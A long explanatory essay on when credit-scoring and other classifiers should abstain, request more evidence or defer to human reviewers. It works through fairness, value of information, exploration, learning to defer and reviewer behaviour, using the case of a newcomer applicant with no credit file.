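The nurse is a case of missing data, while the borrowers whose overdue student loans became "current" are a case of change. If confidence were based on the number of similar past borrowers, it would be as low as possible for the nurse, which is more sensible than the model's 0.80 probability of default. But it would also be low for every small group, so a lender that used this measure would abstain most often on those groups.

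### Two different harms

Abstention can fail to catch confident errors about a group. In the lender's example, abstention withholds 60 of the 90 wrong decisions about majority applicants but only 10 of the 40 about minority applicants. No reviewer sees the other 30 wrong decisions about minority applicants. Under Chow's rule, the nurse would be in the same position as those applicants.

The second harm is that abstentions fall disproportionately on one group. The software withholds decisions about 40% of minority applicants and 11% of majority applicants. Those applicants can face a delay or get no decision at all, which in lending amounts to a refusal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such gaps to predictive uncertainty, which tends to be highest for under-represented groups. The gaps can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns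 of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would prefer not to serve.

Abstention doesn't create any wrong automatic decisions. It reduces the number of wrong automatic decisions about minority applicants from 40 to 30, even though accuracy on the scored cases gets worse. Whether the group ends up better off depends on what happens to the withheld cases. The model was right about 30 of the 40 withheld minority cases, so a reviewer has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on it. For the majority, the threshold is 40%. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would therefore raise the number of correct decisions about majority applicants from 810 to 840 but lower the number about minority applicants from 60 to 58.

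Abstention rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions, with an overall abstention rate of about 20%. The rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. By school year, they ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder mathematics. The paper doesn't classify that gap as unfair, which is reasonable if harder questions are the cause. But a lender that gave the same explanation for a gap between ethnic groups would need to show that the cases were inherently harder, not just harder for a model with little data on one group.

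### What the remedies need

Ordinary abstention does not reliably make predictions fairer. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining reduced the overall error rate, but the gap in favourable predictions between demographic groups grew or shrank unpredictably, much as it did when models abstained at random.

Low starting accuracy causes much of the harm, so developers can try to raise it. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, the groups' starting accuracies were much closer, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the models abstained more. It roughly matched the benchmark, with small gaps on two datasets. The method requires a group label for every training record but not for a new applicant.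 It can work when a group has few examples, since one dataset's smallest group had only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

In *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021), Lee, Bu and colleagues instead require a given level of confidence to carry the same accuracy in every group, a condition called *sufficiency*. If decisions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten for both majority and minority applicants, raising the confidence threshold removes the less reliable decisions in both groups. They proved that abstention then improves accuracy for every group. Their training method penalises a model if knowing a person's group would still help to predict the outcome once the model's internal features are known. *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria* (2022) extends the approach to numerical predictions. Neither version stops abstentions from concentrating in one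 group, because a group can have many low-confidence decisions even if the confidence figures are accurate.

A lender can control how abstentions are spread across groups by giving each group its own threshold. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) shows how to adjust an existing model so that each group has an abstention rate chosen in advance. The software needs each applicant's group as an input to the decision, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. The method also assumes that people without a score are treated fairly afterwards.

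Abstaining at the same rate for every group doesn't fix confident errors. Suppose the lender abstains on 12% of each group, and the withheld minority decisions contain right and wrong ones in the same 3-to-1 ratio as before. Of every 100 minority decisions, 88 remain and 51 of those are right, so minority accuracy still falls, from 60% to 58%.

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) try to deal with both problems in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*. They cap each group's abstention rate and the gap in outcomes between groups, and require that no group's accuracy fall below its level without abstention. An optimisation program then selects which training cases to abstain on and which predictions to reverse, so as to meet these limits with the fewest errors. Because the program requires the true outcomes, which are not available for new people, the researchers train further models to imitate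 its choices. The guarantees therefore hold exactly only for the training data.

Keeping approval rates similar without losing accuracy can require a lender to abstain more often on one group than on another. Suppose the share of creditworthy people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in another, and the model is wrong about 10% of each group. If the lender wants approval rates within 5 points of each other and no loss of accuracy, it has to abstain on at least 5.6% of the more creditworthy group but needn't abstain on the other group at all. The burden then falls on the group that was doing better. Reversing predictions makes both requirements easier to meet, but it can mean refusing people whom the model would have approved.

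*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that withholds predictions that look uncertain or discriminatory and sends them to a human. This could catch some errors that the classifier makes with confidence. The method judges individual predictions by situation testing, which compares the person with similar people from other groups and so depends on finding such people.

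### Abstaining only when the data rule out every decision

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) argues against abstaining when data are thin, because this penalises minorities for being few. In a standard census dataset, 37% of non-white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer people with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

Their method abstains for a different reason. If T of the N people in a set had the outcome, the method represents the true rate by a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution, with mean (T + 1)/(N + 2). It then calculates whether another N people from the same population could plausibly all have the outcome, or all lack it. Both are plausible if 3 out of 6 people had it, but neither is if 51 out of 100 did. For the set of 100, the method abstains, because any single decision for the whole set would be wrong about roughly half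 of the people in it. For the set of six, it chooses a decision that keeps the totals plausible in all the larger groups those people belong to.

The method abstained on 50.4% of people in the census data, 9.6% in a dataset on reoffending and 11.3% in one on bank marketing. On everyone else it was more accurate than the three models it was compared with. But O'Neill and Costello measured its accuracy on the same data it had learned from. When a person's record is unique, the only outcome the data contains for that record is the person's own, and the method tends to predict it. So the results don't show how well the method would predict for new applicants, which O'Neill and Costello leave to future work.

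The rule also fits lending poorly. An applicant whose record matches those of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom repaid, would get no decision, because it is implausible that all 1,000 people in another such set would default. Under Chow's rule, the lender would refuse this applicant on good evidence. Small sets do get decisions, but these depend partly on larger groups, which an unfamiliar person may not resemble either.

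### When a person belongs to no recorded group

Every one of these remedies relies on categories that somebody has recorded.

| Remedy | What it needs | What happens to someone in no recorded group |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Groups and outcomes in the training data | Training can't reduce errors on a group it has no examples of |
| Sufficiency | Groups and outcomes in the training data | Nobody can check what confidence means for this person |
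| Group-specific thresholds | Each applicant's group at the time of the decision | The person gets the threshold of some other group |
| Limits on abstention and accuracy | Groups and outcomes in the training data | The choice comes from models that had no similar cases to imitate |
| Bayesian method | Outcomes, and records sorted into categories | The method tries both outcomes, and may abstain |

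The Bayesian method has a provisional procedure for a record it has never encountered. It solves the whole problem twice, adding the person to the data with a different outcome each time. If only one version is consistent with the rest of the data, it predicts that outcome. If both are consistent but lead to different predictions, or if neither is consistent, it abstains. One extra record would hardly change the totals for any large group, so the method would probably abstain on the nurse. Abstaining is the right result, but the method has to repeat the calculation for every such applicant.

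The nurse belongs to some recorded groups, such as an age band, but they aren't the relevant ones. Suppose 1% of the men and 1% of the women who apply are newcomers. If the lender abstains on all of them, each sex's abstention rate rises by at most one percentage point, and the rates can stay equal. The lender can therefore be fair between men and women while refusing to score any newcomer, or while scoring all of them wrongly.

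If the lender treats newcomers as a separate group, it can immediately count how often the evaluator abstains on them, but it still has no repayment outcomes for measuring accuracy. Even counting abstentions is difficult for people whose entries are ordinary individually but rare in combination, because nobody has defined them as a group.

The missing-data check spares newcomers a confident refusal, but it harms them in another way by leaving all of them without an automatic decision. If 85% of newcomers would repay, automatic refusals are right for only 15% of them, so almost any competent review would be an improvement. But if the lender treats a missing score as a reason to refuse, the nurse is still refused.

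## Asking for other evidence

A lender with no usable score for the nurse can ask for other evidence instead of refusing the loan or handing the file to a reviewer. It could request records of the nurse's eight months of rent payments and of any loans the nurse repaid abroad. Asking takes time and money, so it makes sense only if the answer could change the decision.

### What the nurse's records are worth

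The *value of information* is the average amount a decision-maker would save by seeing a piece of evidence before deciding. To calculate it, the lender takes the expected cost of the best decision it can make now and subtracts the average expected cost of the best decisions it could make after each possible answer.

The lender first replaces the model's unsupported 0.20 with an assumed repayment probability of 0.6. With the same cost table as before, approving the loan costs 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 on average and refusing it costs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The best immediate decision costs 1.6, while a human review costs 1.

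Now suppose the lender asks for a rent and foreign bank record. Such a record looks good for 90% of people who would repay and for 30% of people who would not. Out of 100 applicants like the nurse, the results would be:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record looks good | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Record looks bad | 6 | 28 | 34 |

Of the 66 people with good records, 82% would repay, which is above the 75% needed for approval. Of the other 34, only 18% would repay, so the lender refuses them. It makes 12 bad loans at a cost of 4 each and six wrongful refusals at a cost of 3 each. The total cost is 66, or 0.66 per applicant, so the record is worth 1.6 − 0.66 = 0.94. If asking for it costs 0.2, the total rises to 0.86 per applicant, which is still less than the cost of a review.

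The record is worth 0.94 to the lender if the alternative is to decide without further evidence. But the lender could also get a review for 1, so it shouldn't pay more than 0.34 for the record.

The same record is worth nothing for the borrower with 24 on-time payments, because the lender would approve the loan even if a bad result lowered that borrower's probability of repaying from 0.97 to 0.82. It also isn't worth requesting for the second applicant, whose 0.20 comes from 1,000 similar borrowers. Refusing that applicant immediately costs 0.60, while asking for the record first costs 0.68, even if the lender makes the best use of it.

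The lender would have reached the same conclusion about the nurse if it had started from the model's 0.20. An evaluator that calculates the value of information from an unsupported score can reject the evidence that would correct that score.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The 0.6, the 90% and the 30% are also assumptions about an unfamiliar person. The lender has replaced one unsupported number with three, which is an improvement only if asking would still be the right decision if those numbers were wrong by a plausible amount.

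Suppose the lender asks for the record, approves the loan if the record looks good and refuses it if the record looks bad. The table shows what this plan would cost if one assumption were wrong.

| What is actually true | Cost of the plan | Cheapest other option |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions are right | 0.86 | Review, 1.00 |
| 85% of such newcomers would repay | 0.64 | Approve, 0.60 |
| 20% of such newcomers would repay | 1.22 | Refuse, 0.60 |
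| The record looks good for only 60% of those who would repay | 1.40 | Review, 1.00 |
| The record looks good for 60% of those who would default | 1.34 | Review, 1.00 |

If the other two assumptions hold, the plan costs less than a review as long as more than 44% of such newcomers would repay, which is a fair amount below the assumed 60%. There is less room for error about the record, which has to look good for more than 82% of people who would repay and for fewer than 39% of people who would default.

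The lender can partly check those two figures by collecting rent records from existing borrowers, whose repayment outcomes it already knows. This would show whether rent records predict repayment among people with ordinary credit files, but not whether the relationship is the same for newcomers or whether the lender's staff can read a foreign bank statement correctly.

### Why a better model is not enough

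An evaluator wouldn't need to ask for other evidence if a more sophisticated model could get the answer from the existing file. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson tested this idea on US mortgage applicants, using credit reports from a panel of 50 million people. They first measured how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, separated people who later defaulted from those who didn't. Its accuracy, measured by AUC, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. In their model of the mortgage market, the random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

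Blattner and Nelson considered two explanations for the gap. The scoring formula might suit the majority better, or the credit files might contain less useful information about minorities. To test the first, they built their own models from up to 219 facts in each file, then trained a separate model for each group and gave the groups equal weight. Neither change had much effect on the gap, whether they used a simple formula or modern machine learning.

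Differences in the files themselves explained much more, accounting for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap between groups. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types also made files less informative.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no earlier default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some lenders don't report missed payments, but adding data on payday loans didn't narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and asking for more documents won't remove it.

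Everyone in the study had a credit file, so its figures don't directly describe the nurse, who has none. But having no file is the extreme case of having a thin one, so a better model is even less likely to help.

### Bank accounts and rent

Bank statements are an obvious substitute because they show income, savings and regular bills. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the US non-profit FinRegLab, tested them on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A conventional model using credit reports had an AUC of 0.865. Adding bank data raised the AUC by 0.003, switching to machine learning raised it by 0.018, and doing both raised it by 0.020.

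These results don't necessarily contradict Blattner and Nelson, even though the better model helped far more than the new data. Blattner and Nelson were trying to explain a gap between groups, while Zhao and Cochran's figures measure overall accuracy. Zhao and Cochran's sample also contained few people with little or no credit history, so most files were already informative and a bank statement had less to add. They expect larger gains for people without credit histories but say their data can't confirm this.

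Research on business lending offers some support for that expectation. FinRegLab (2025) reports that in a study of over 38,000 small-business loans, bank data were particularly helpful for judging young companies. Like the nurse, a new company has a short record, though its cash flow may not predict loan repayment in the same way as a person's.

More evidence can also count against an applicant. At a strict limit on predicted risk, adding bank data to Zhao and Cochran's conventional model reduced approvals among low- and moderate-income consumers from 40.3% to 38.5%. The share of eventual defaulters who were approved also fell, from 6.7% to 5.6%, but some people who would have repaid may have lost approval too.

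Rent payments are another source of evidence. *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) summarises a randomised trial by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, with 269 tenants in subsidised housing. Reporting their rent payments to credit bureaus raised their chance of having a credit score by 12 percentage points. The trial was short and overlapped with pandemic aid for renters. It also measured whether tenants got scores, which doesn't show how well the scores predicted repayment.

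Toh (2026), in *Building Credit with Rent Data*, estimates from a national survey that about 43% of US renters could see relatively large improvements in their credit scores if their rent payments were reported. Another 17% could see modest improvements or declines. Among renters who had unmet credit needs and probably had low scores or none, around 40% had fallen behind on rent.

A lender has to know which kind of rent record it is getting. Under "full-file" reporting, credit bureaus receive both on-time and late payments. "Positive-only" reporting leaves out the late ones, and Toh thinks it would do more to improve access to credit. But leaving them out also improves the records of people who would default. If the share of those people with good-looking records rose from 30% to 60%, the plan for the nurse would cost 1.34 instead of 0.86. The lender could look for missing months, as Toh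 suspects landlords might, but a gap can also mean that the tenant moved or the landlord forgot to send a report.

### Learning from people the lender would have refused

The lender can't easily improve its three assumptions because it observes outcomes only for people it accepted (the *selective labels problem*), and these include no newcomers. Blattner and Nelson dealt with this problem partly by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans. The nurse has no other debts in the country, so that method wouldn't work here.

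The remaining option is *exploration*, which means accepting some people partly to find out how they do. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some applicants with relatively low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied the idea to job interviews. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only about 10% of the interviews led to a hire. A conventional model would recommend the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The researchers compared this with an *upper-confidence-bound* rule, which gives each applicant the score

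predicted chance of hiring + αB(x),

where B(x) = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x is the applicant's record, x̄ is the average record, and V adds up how the past records vary around that average. With n past records, B(x) is roughly the Mahalanobis distance divided by √n, so it shrinks as records accumulate. The researchers set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of being hired.

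Suppose there are 2,500 past records. One applicant has a predicted chance of 0.15 and a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and another has a predicted chance of 0.10 and a distance of 3. Their scores are 0.19 and 0.22, so the company interviews the second, less familiar applicant. The bonus for being unusual shrinks as the company gathers records, so with 10,000 records and the same distances, the scores would be 0.17 and 0.16, and the company would interview the first applicant.

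The researchers trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then tested them on later ones. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had, and learned from the outcomes of its choices after every 100 applicants.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
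| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose people who were much more likely to be hired, but the conventional model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. The exploring model more than doubled that share, though its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the conventional model's.

The 32% and 27% are estimates, because the models often chose people the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with this.

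The first considered only people the company had interviewed. The researchers ranked them once by the exploring model's score and once by the score of a second model that imitated the recruiters. Among people in the top half of only one ranking, 17% of those chosen by the exploring model were hired, compared with 6% of those chosen by the second model.

The second method produced the hiring rates in the table by giving more weight to people whom recruiters rarely chose. Suppose the model would interview 50 theatre graduates, but recruiters interviewed five of them and the company hired one. Each of the five represents ten graduates, so the estimate is ten hires out of 50. This works only if recruiters had no useful private information when they picked those five. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't.

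The third method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. The applicants strict recruiters chose did no better in interviews, though they should have if recruiters were good at spotting hidden talent. The researchers also estimated outcomes for people who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. About 8.5% of those with high exploration scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

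Being hired also isn't the same as doing the job well, and the company had performance ratings for very few people. The researchers found no evidence that either model learned during the 16-month test, so the evidence for a long-term benefit from exploration comes from theory and simulations. The real data do support the claim that choosing unusual applicants didn't drastically lower the hiring rate.

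The reweighting method would fail for the nurse's lender. It requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of acceptance, and if the lender has refused all newcomers, there is nobody to reweight. The exploration formula also fails if the lender records a blank history in a separate field, because everyone in the training data has the same value in that field, so V has no inverse. A standard fix is to add a small constant, but the size of the nurse's bonus then depends largely on that constant.

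Exploration is also riskier in lending than in hiring. A disappointing interview wastes a few hours, while a default can leave a newcomer with debt and a damaged credit record. Small loans would limit the harm. Suppose the lender makes 20 loans to newcomers at a tenth of the usual size, and the losses shrink in proportion. If eight people default, the lender loses 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 units, about the cost of three reviews. Twelve repayments out of 20 would suggest a true repayment rate between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it would be the lender's first estimate based on newcomers.

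The lender would also have to lend to some people whose rent records looked bad. If it lent only to those with good records, it would never learn how many of the others would have repaid, and would recreate the selective labels problem one step later.

### Choosing the next question

The lender could ask for many things besides a rent record. In the simplest method, the evaluator takes each possible question and adds the cost of asking it to the average cost of deciding after the answer. It asks the question with the lowest total, updates the probability, and repeats this until no remaining question is worth its cost.

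A question can cost little and still not be worth asking. Suppose payslips cost 0.05 to request but look good for 95% of people who would repay and 80% of people who would not. Starting from 0.6, asking for them first costs 1.03 in total, which is worse than going directly to a review, because most people's payslips would look good and leave the lender still unsure. But if the nurse has already supplied a good rent record, the same payslips are just worth requesting. They reduce the expected cost from 0.73 to 0.71, because a bad payslip would now lead the lender to order a review instead of approving the loan. (This assumes that the two documents are unrelated once we know whether the nurse would repay.) Choosing one question at a time can therefore miss a useful combination, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

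Many systems instead ask the question that is expected to reduce entropy the most. This is convenient when nobody has agreed on how bad each kind of error is, but it can lead them to ask questions that make a probability more precise without changing any decision.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), by Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, uses extra questions to reduce differences in accuracy. Most fairness methods take each person's record as fixed and adjust the model or its thresholds. Active fairness lets the decision-maker collect more information about the people or groups that the initial record describes badly. On real datasets, this could equalise groups' error rates while performing better than methods that do so by randomising some decisions. For the nurse's lender, it would mean spending more of its budget for documents on people with thin files. The method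 still needs past cases with both the extra information and the outcome, so the lender can't use it to learn how useful a foreign bank record is.

A language model can also write its own questions. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) describes a method in which the model proposes several questions, simulates the possible answers and follow-ups, and picks the question that should narrow the possibilities fastest. Across medical diagnosis, technical troubleshooting and Twenty Questions, the method raised the success rate by 38% on average compared with simply prompting the model.

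But a model that can ask questions may not ask them well. *MediQ* (2024) gave language models incomplete descriptions of patients and let them request more facts before answering. Just telling the models to ask questions made their medical reasoning worse. They did better when a separate step first estimated whether they had enough information to answer, though not as well as when they had all the facts from the start. Both papers tested models that are now more than two years old, and current models may choose questions better. Training can also teach a model when to ask.

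Medical puzzles and guessing games have correct answers that researchers can check, but a lender's language model would have to guess how well each document predicts repayment by people like the nurse. It could ask sensible questions and still misjudge which answers should change its decision.

### What asking costs the applicant

The cost of 0.2 has to include the applicant's time and money as well as the lender's. The nurse may have to contact a former bank in another time zone, pay for a translation and wait several weeks. If these bring the total above 0.34, a human review is better.

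The burden also falls more heavily on some groups than others. In the earlier example of abstention, the software withheld decisions about 40% of minority applicants and 11% of majority applicants. If the lender asked all of them for documents, minority applicants would be almost four times as likely to have to find them. Asking for documents is still better than refusing these applicants, but the lender should count requests and delays by group and pay for translations if it can.

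Asking for more evidence can also intrude on applicants' privacy. *Give Me Some Credit!* (Bradford, 2023) reports that consumers' concerns about data use and privacy help explain why few lenders use alternative data. Bank statements can reveal medical treatment, political donations and money sent to relatives. Applicants can decline to share them, but consent doesn't mean much if refusing means losing the loan. The value of information suggests a limit, since a detail that couldn't change the decision isn't worth collecting. A lender that needs to check only rent and income could ask for those monthly totals instead of a full record of the applicant's spending.

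The same details can act as proxies for protected traits. A model could learn to treat transfers to a particular country, or donations to a mosque, as signs of risk. Removing race or religion from the inputs wouldn't prevent this. The lender can reduce the risk by giving the model only a few facts from the statement, such as the number of rent payments made on time. It should also base the request on the blank history instead of the applicant's birthplace, so that a citizen returning from abroad gets the same treatment as the nurse.

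Protected traits aren't essential to exploration either. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, which was still higher than the share among applicants the recruiters chose. The hiring rate fell only slightly. The model still used other facts that may be related to race, such as where applicants had studied.

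The most serious objection is that some people have nothing to send. About one American adult in eight has no credit score, and Zhao and Cochran cite a survey in which 6.4% of adults had no bank account. How much the two groups overlap is unknown, but as many as half of the people without scores might have no bank statements. Others pay rent in cash or have fled a country whose banks no longer answer letters.

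Suppose 30% of newcomers can't supply the record, for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. If the lender treats a missing record as a bad one and refuses those applicants, the average cost of asking rises from 0.86 to 1.20, which is worse than sending every newcomer to a reviewer. If the lender instead sends only those applicants to a reviewer, the average cost is 0.96, and asking is still worthwhile.

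## Flagging the case or passing it to a human

Some newcomers can't supply a rent record, and others supply one that is inconclusive. A person then has to judge the application without a usable score. The lender has to decide which applications to send to a reviewer and what to show the reviewer.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, whoever does it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this is a mistake because reviewers have weaknesses too. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. An ordinary abstention rule would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For the same reason, a model should send a reviewer fewer cases from a group that the reviewer is biased against.

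They called their alternative *learning to defer*. Training minimises the combined errors of the model and the reviewer:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × reviewer's loss],

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this becomes ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty. The lender's cost table, with its flat cost of 1 for a review, is an example.

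Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The model should defer if

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(model's best guess is right | x).

To learn this rule, the software needs past cases that include the person's record, the true outcome and the reviewer's decision. The model has one output for each possible outcome and one for "defer". On each past case, training raises the output for the true outcome, and also the "defer" output if the reviewer was right. When a new record arrives, the software acts on the highest output.

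Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag imagine a reviewer who judges the larger of two groups perfectly and a model too simple to fit both. If the developers train the model alone, it will be fitted to everybody and probably do badly on both groups. If they train it with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group while the rule sends the larger one to the reviewer. This could help an under-represented group, provided the group appears in the data at all.

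### Why the method misses the nurse

Suppose the lender's reviewers were right about 70% of past applicants, whatever the record looked like. The software sends the borrower with a repayment probability of 0.65 to a reviewer, because the model's 65% confidence is below the reviewers' 70% accuracy. The nurse's score of 0.20 means the model gives an 80% chance of default. That is above 70%, so the software refuses the loan without sending the case to a reviewer.

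Both numbers in that comparison come from past borrowers, and neither applies to the nurse. If 85% of newcomers would repay, the refusal has a 15% chance of being right, not 80%. The reviewers' accuracy on newcomers is unknown. A more elaborate model would estimate their accuracy separately for each record, but for a blank file its "defer" output is an extrapolation, like its other outputs.

The lender can't easily fill this gap because of the selective labels problem, which also affects fraud detection, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out.

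Some direct evidence suggests that learned deferral gets worse on unfamiliar cases. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, trained models to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty is high. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise.

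They then added noise or blur to the test images. On the noisy images, one of the learned methods consistently passed cases to a human when the model had classified them correctly and kept the ones it had got wrong. Even on ordinary images, this method had learned to defer mostly those that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model could classify them. Some of the uncertainty-based methods held up better, though one of them did badly even on ordinary images.

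The study covers only two learned methods and one main dataset, and noise is a mild kind of unfamiliarity. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a camera that was new to the models, none of the models classified them well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral methods. The uncertainty-based methods also wouldn't help the nurse, whose score looks confident. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists a change in the relationship between records and outcomes as one situation where confidence-based deferral can fail.

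So the lender shouldn't use learned deferral to decide whether a reviewer sees the nurse's file. The missing-data check can send the file directly to a reviewer, and learned deferral can handle applicants who pass that check.

Passing the case to a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a better decision. Madras and colleagues assume that the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as the results of further medical tests. A loan officer who gets only the blank file has no extra information. The evaluator therefore has a reason to ask for evidence first and send the reviewer whatever arrives.

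### Reviewers' time

The basic form of learning to defer also assumes that a reviewer is always free. The novelty detector described earlier raised 585 alarms per 10,000 applicants, which would take 195 hours to review at 20 minutes a file. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* calls this assumption a blind spot of the method. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, the basic rule sends that analyst every case, rather than only the cases the others would probably get wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead assigns cases across the whole team, within the limits of people's capacity.

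Deferring a fixed share of cases to people can work well if the model handles most cases reliably. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) designed a system for wildlife cameras that defers 1% of images. They estimate that it would reduce the number of images people have to check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the time this takes from 302 hours to about three.

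The burden of one more handover also depends on how many files are already waiting, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 files a day on average, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary randomly. By a standard formula from queueing theory, a file takes an average of a quarter of a day, including the wait, if 16 arrive each day, but a full day if 19 do.

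When time is short, the lender should start with the files where a review saves the most. For the borrower at 0.65, a review costs 1 and the best automatic decision costs 1.40, so reviewing the file saves 0.40. The lender assumes the nurse has a 0.6 probability of repaying, so the best automatic decision costs 1.60 and a review saves 0.60. The nurse's file should therefore go first, even though ranking by the model's confidence would put it behind the borrower's.

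Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper proposes a deferral rule, tested with simulated reviewers, that tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy starts to fall. A lender couldn't easily use this rule, because it may take months or years to learn whether a loan decision was right. It could more easily limit how many unfamiliar files one person handles in a day.

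### What reviewers do after a handover

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral from records of decisions people made on their own. This assumes that people make the same decisions when a model hands them the case. Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption with 198 people, who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras showed an animal.

Each person saw 80 images that the model had deferred, chosen so that the model's prediction was right for half. The researchers varied whether people saw that prediction and whether they were told that the model had deferred.

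| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral as a sign that an image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The researchers don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but their results differed in other ways.

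All four figures are also low compared with the accuracy of the volunteers who originally labelled the wildlife collection, who were right about 96% of the time. Those volunteers were different people, and most of their images were easier, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a handover. But it shows why a lender can't assume its reviewers will be as accurate as usual on the files its model can't handle.

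Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, got a less encouraging result from 259 clinicians. The clinicians were asked to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's predictions for all three conditions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

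These are the results for the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference (55% versus 62%) was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to about their original level, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions.

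Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Before the six cases with AI, every clinician in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but that evidently wasn't enough.

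The increase in missed treatments came mostly from the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool at work. Their rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the model deferred, while the rate among the 78 who had used one rose from 35% to 37%. Experience may teach people what a deferral means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between such groups.

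The study has other limitations. The cases were written summaries in an online survey, so nobody's health was at stake, and the clinicians had little training with the tool. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would choose less accurately.

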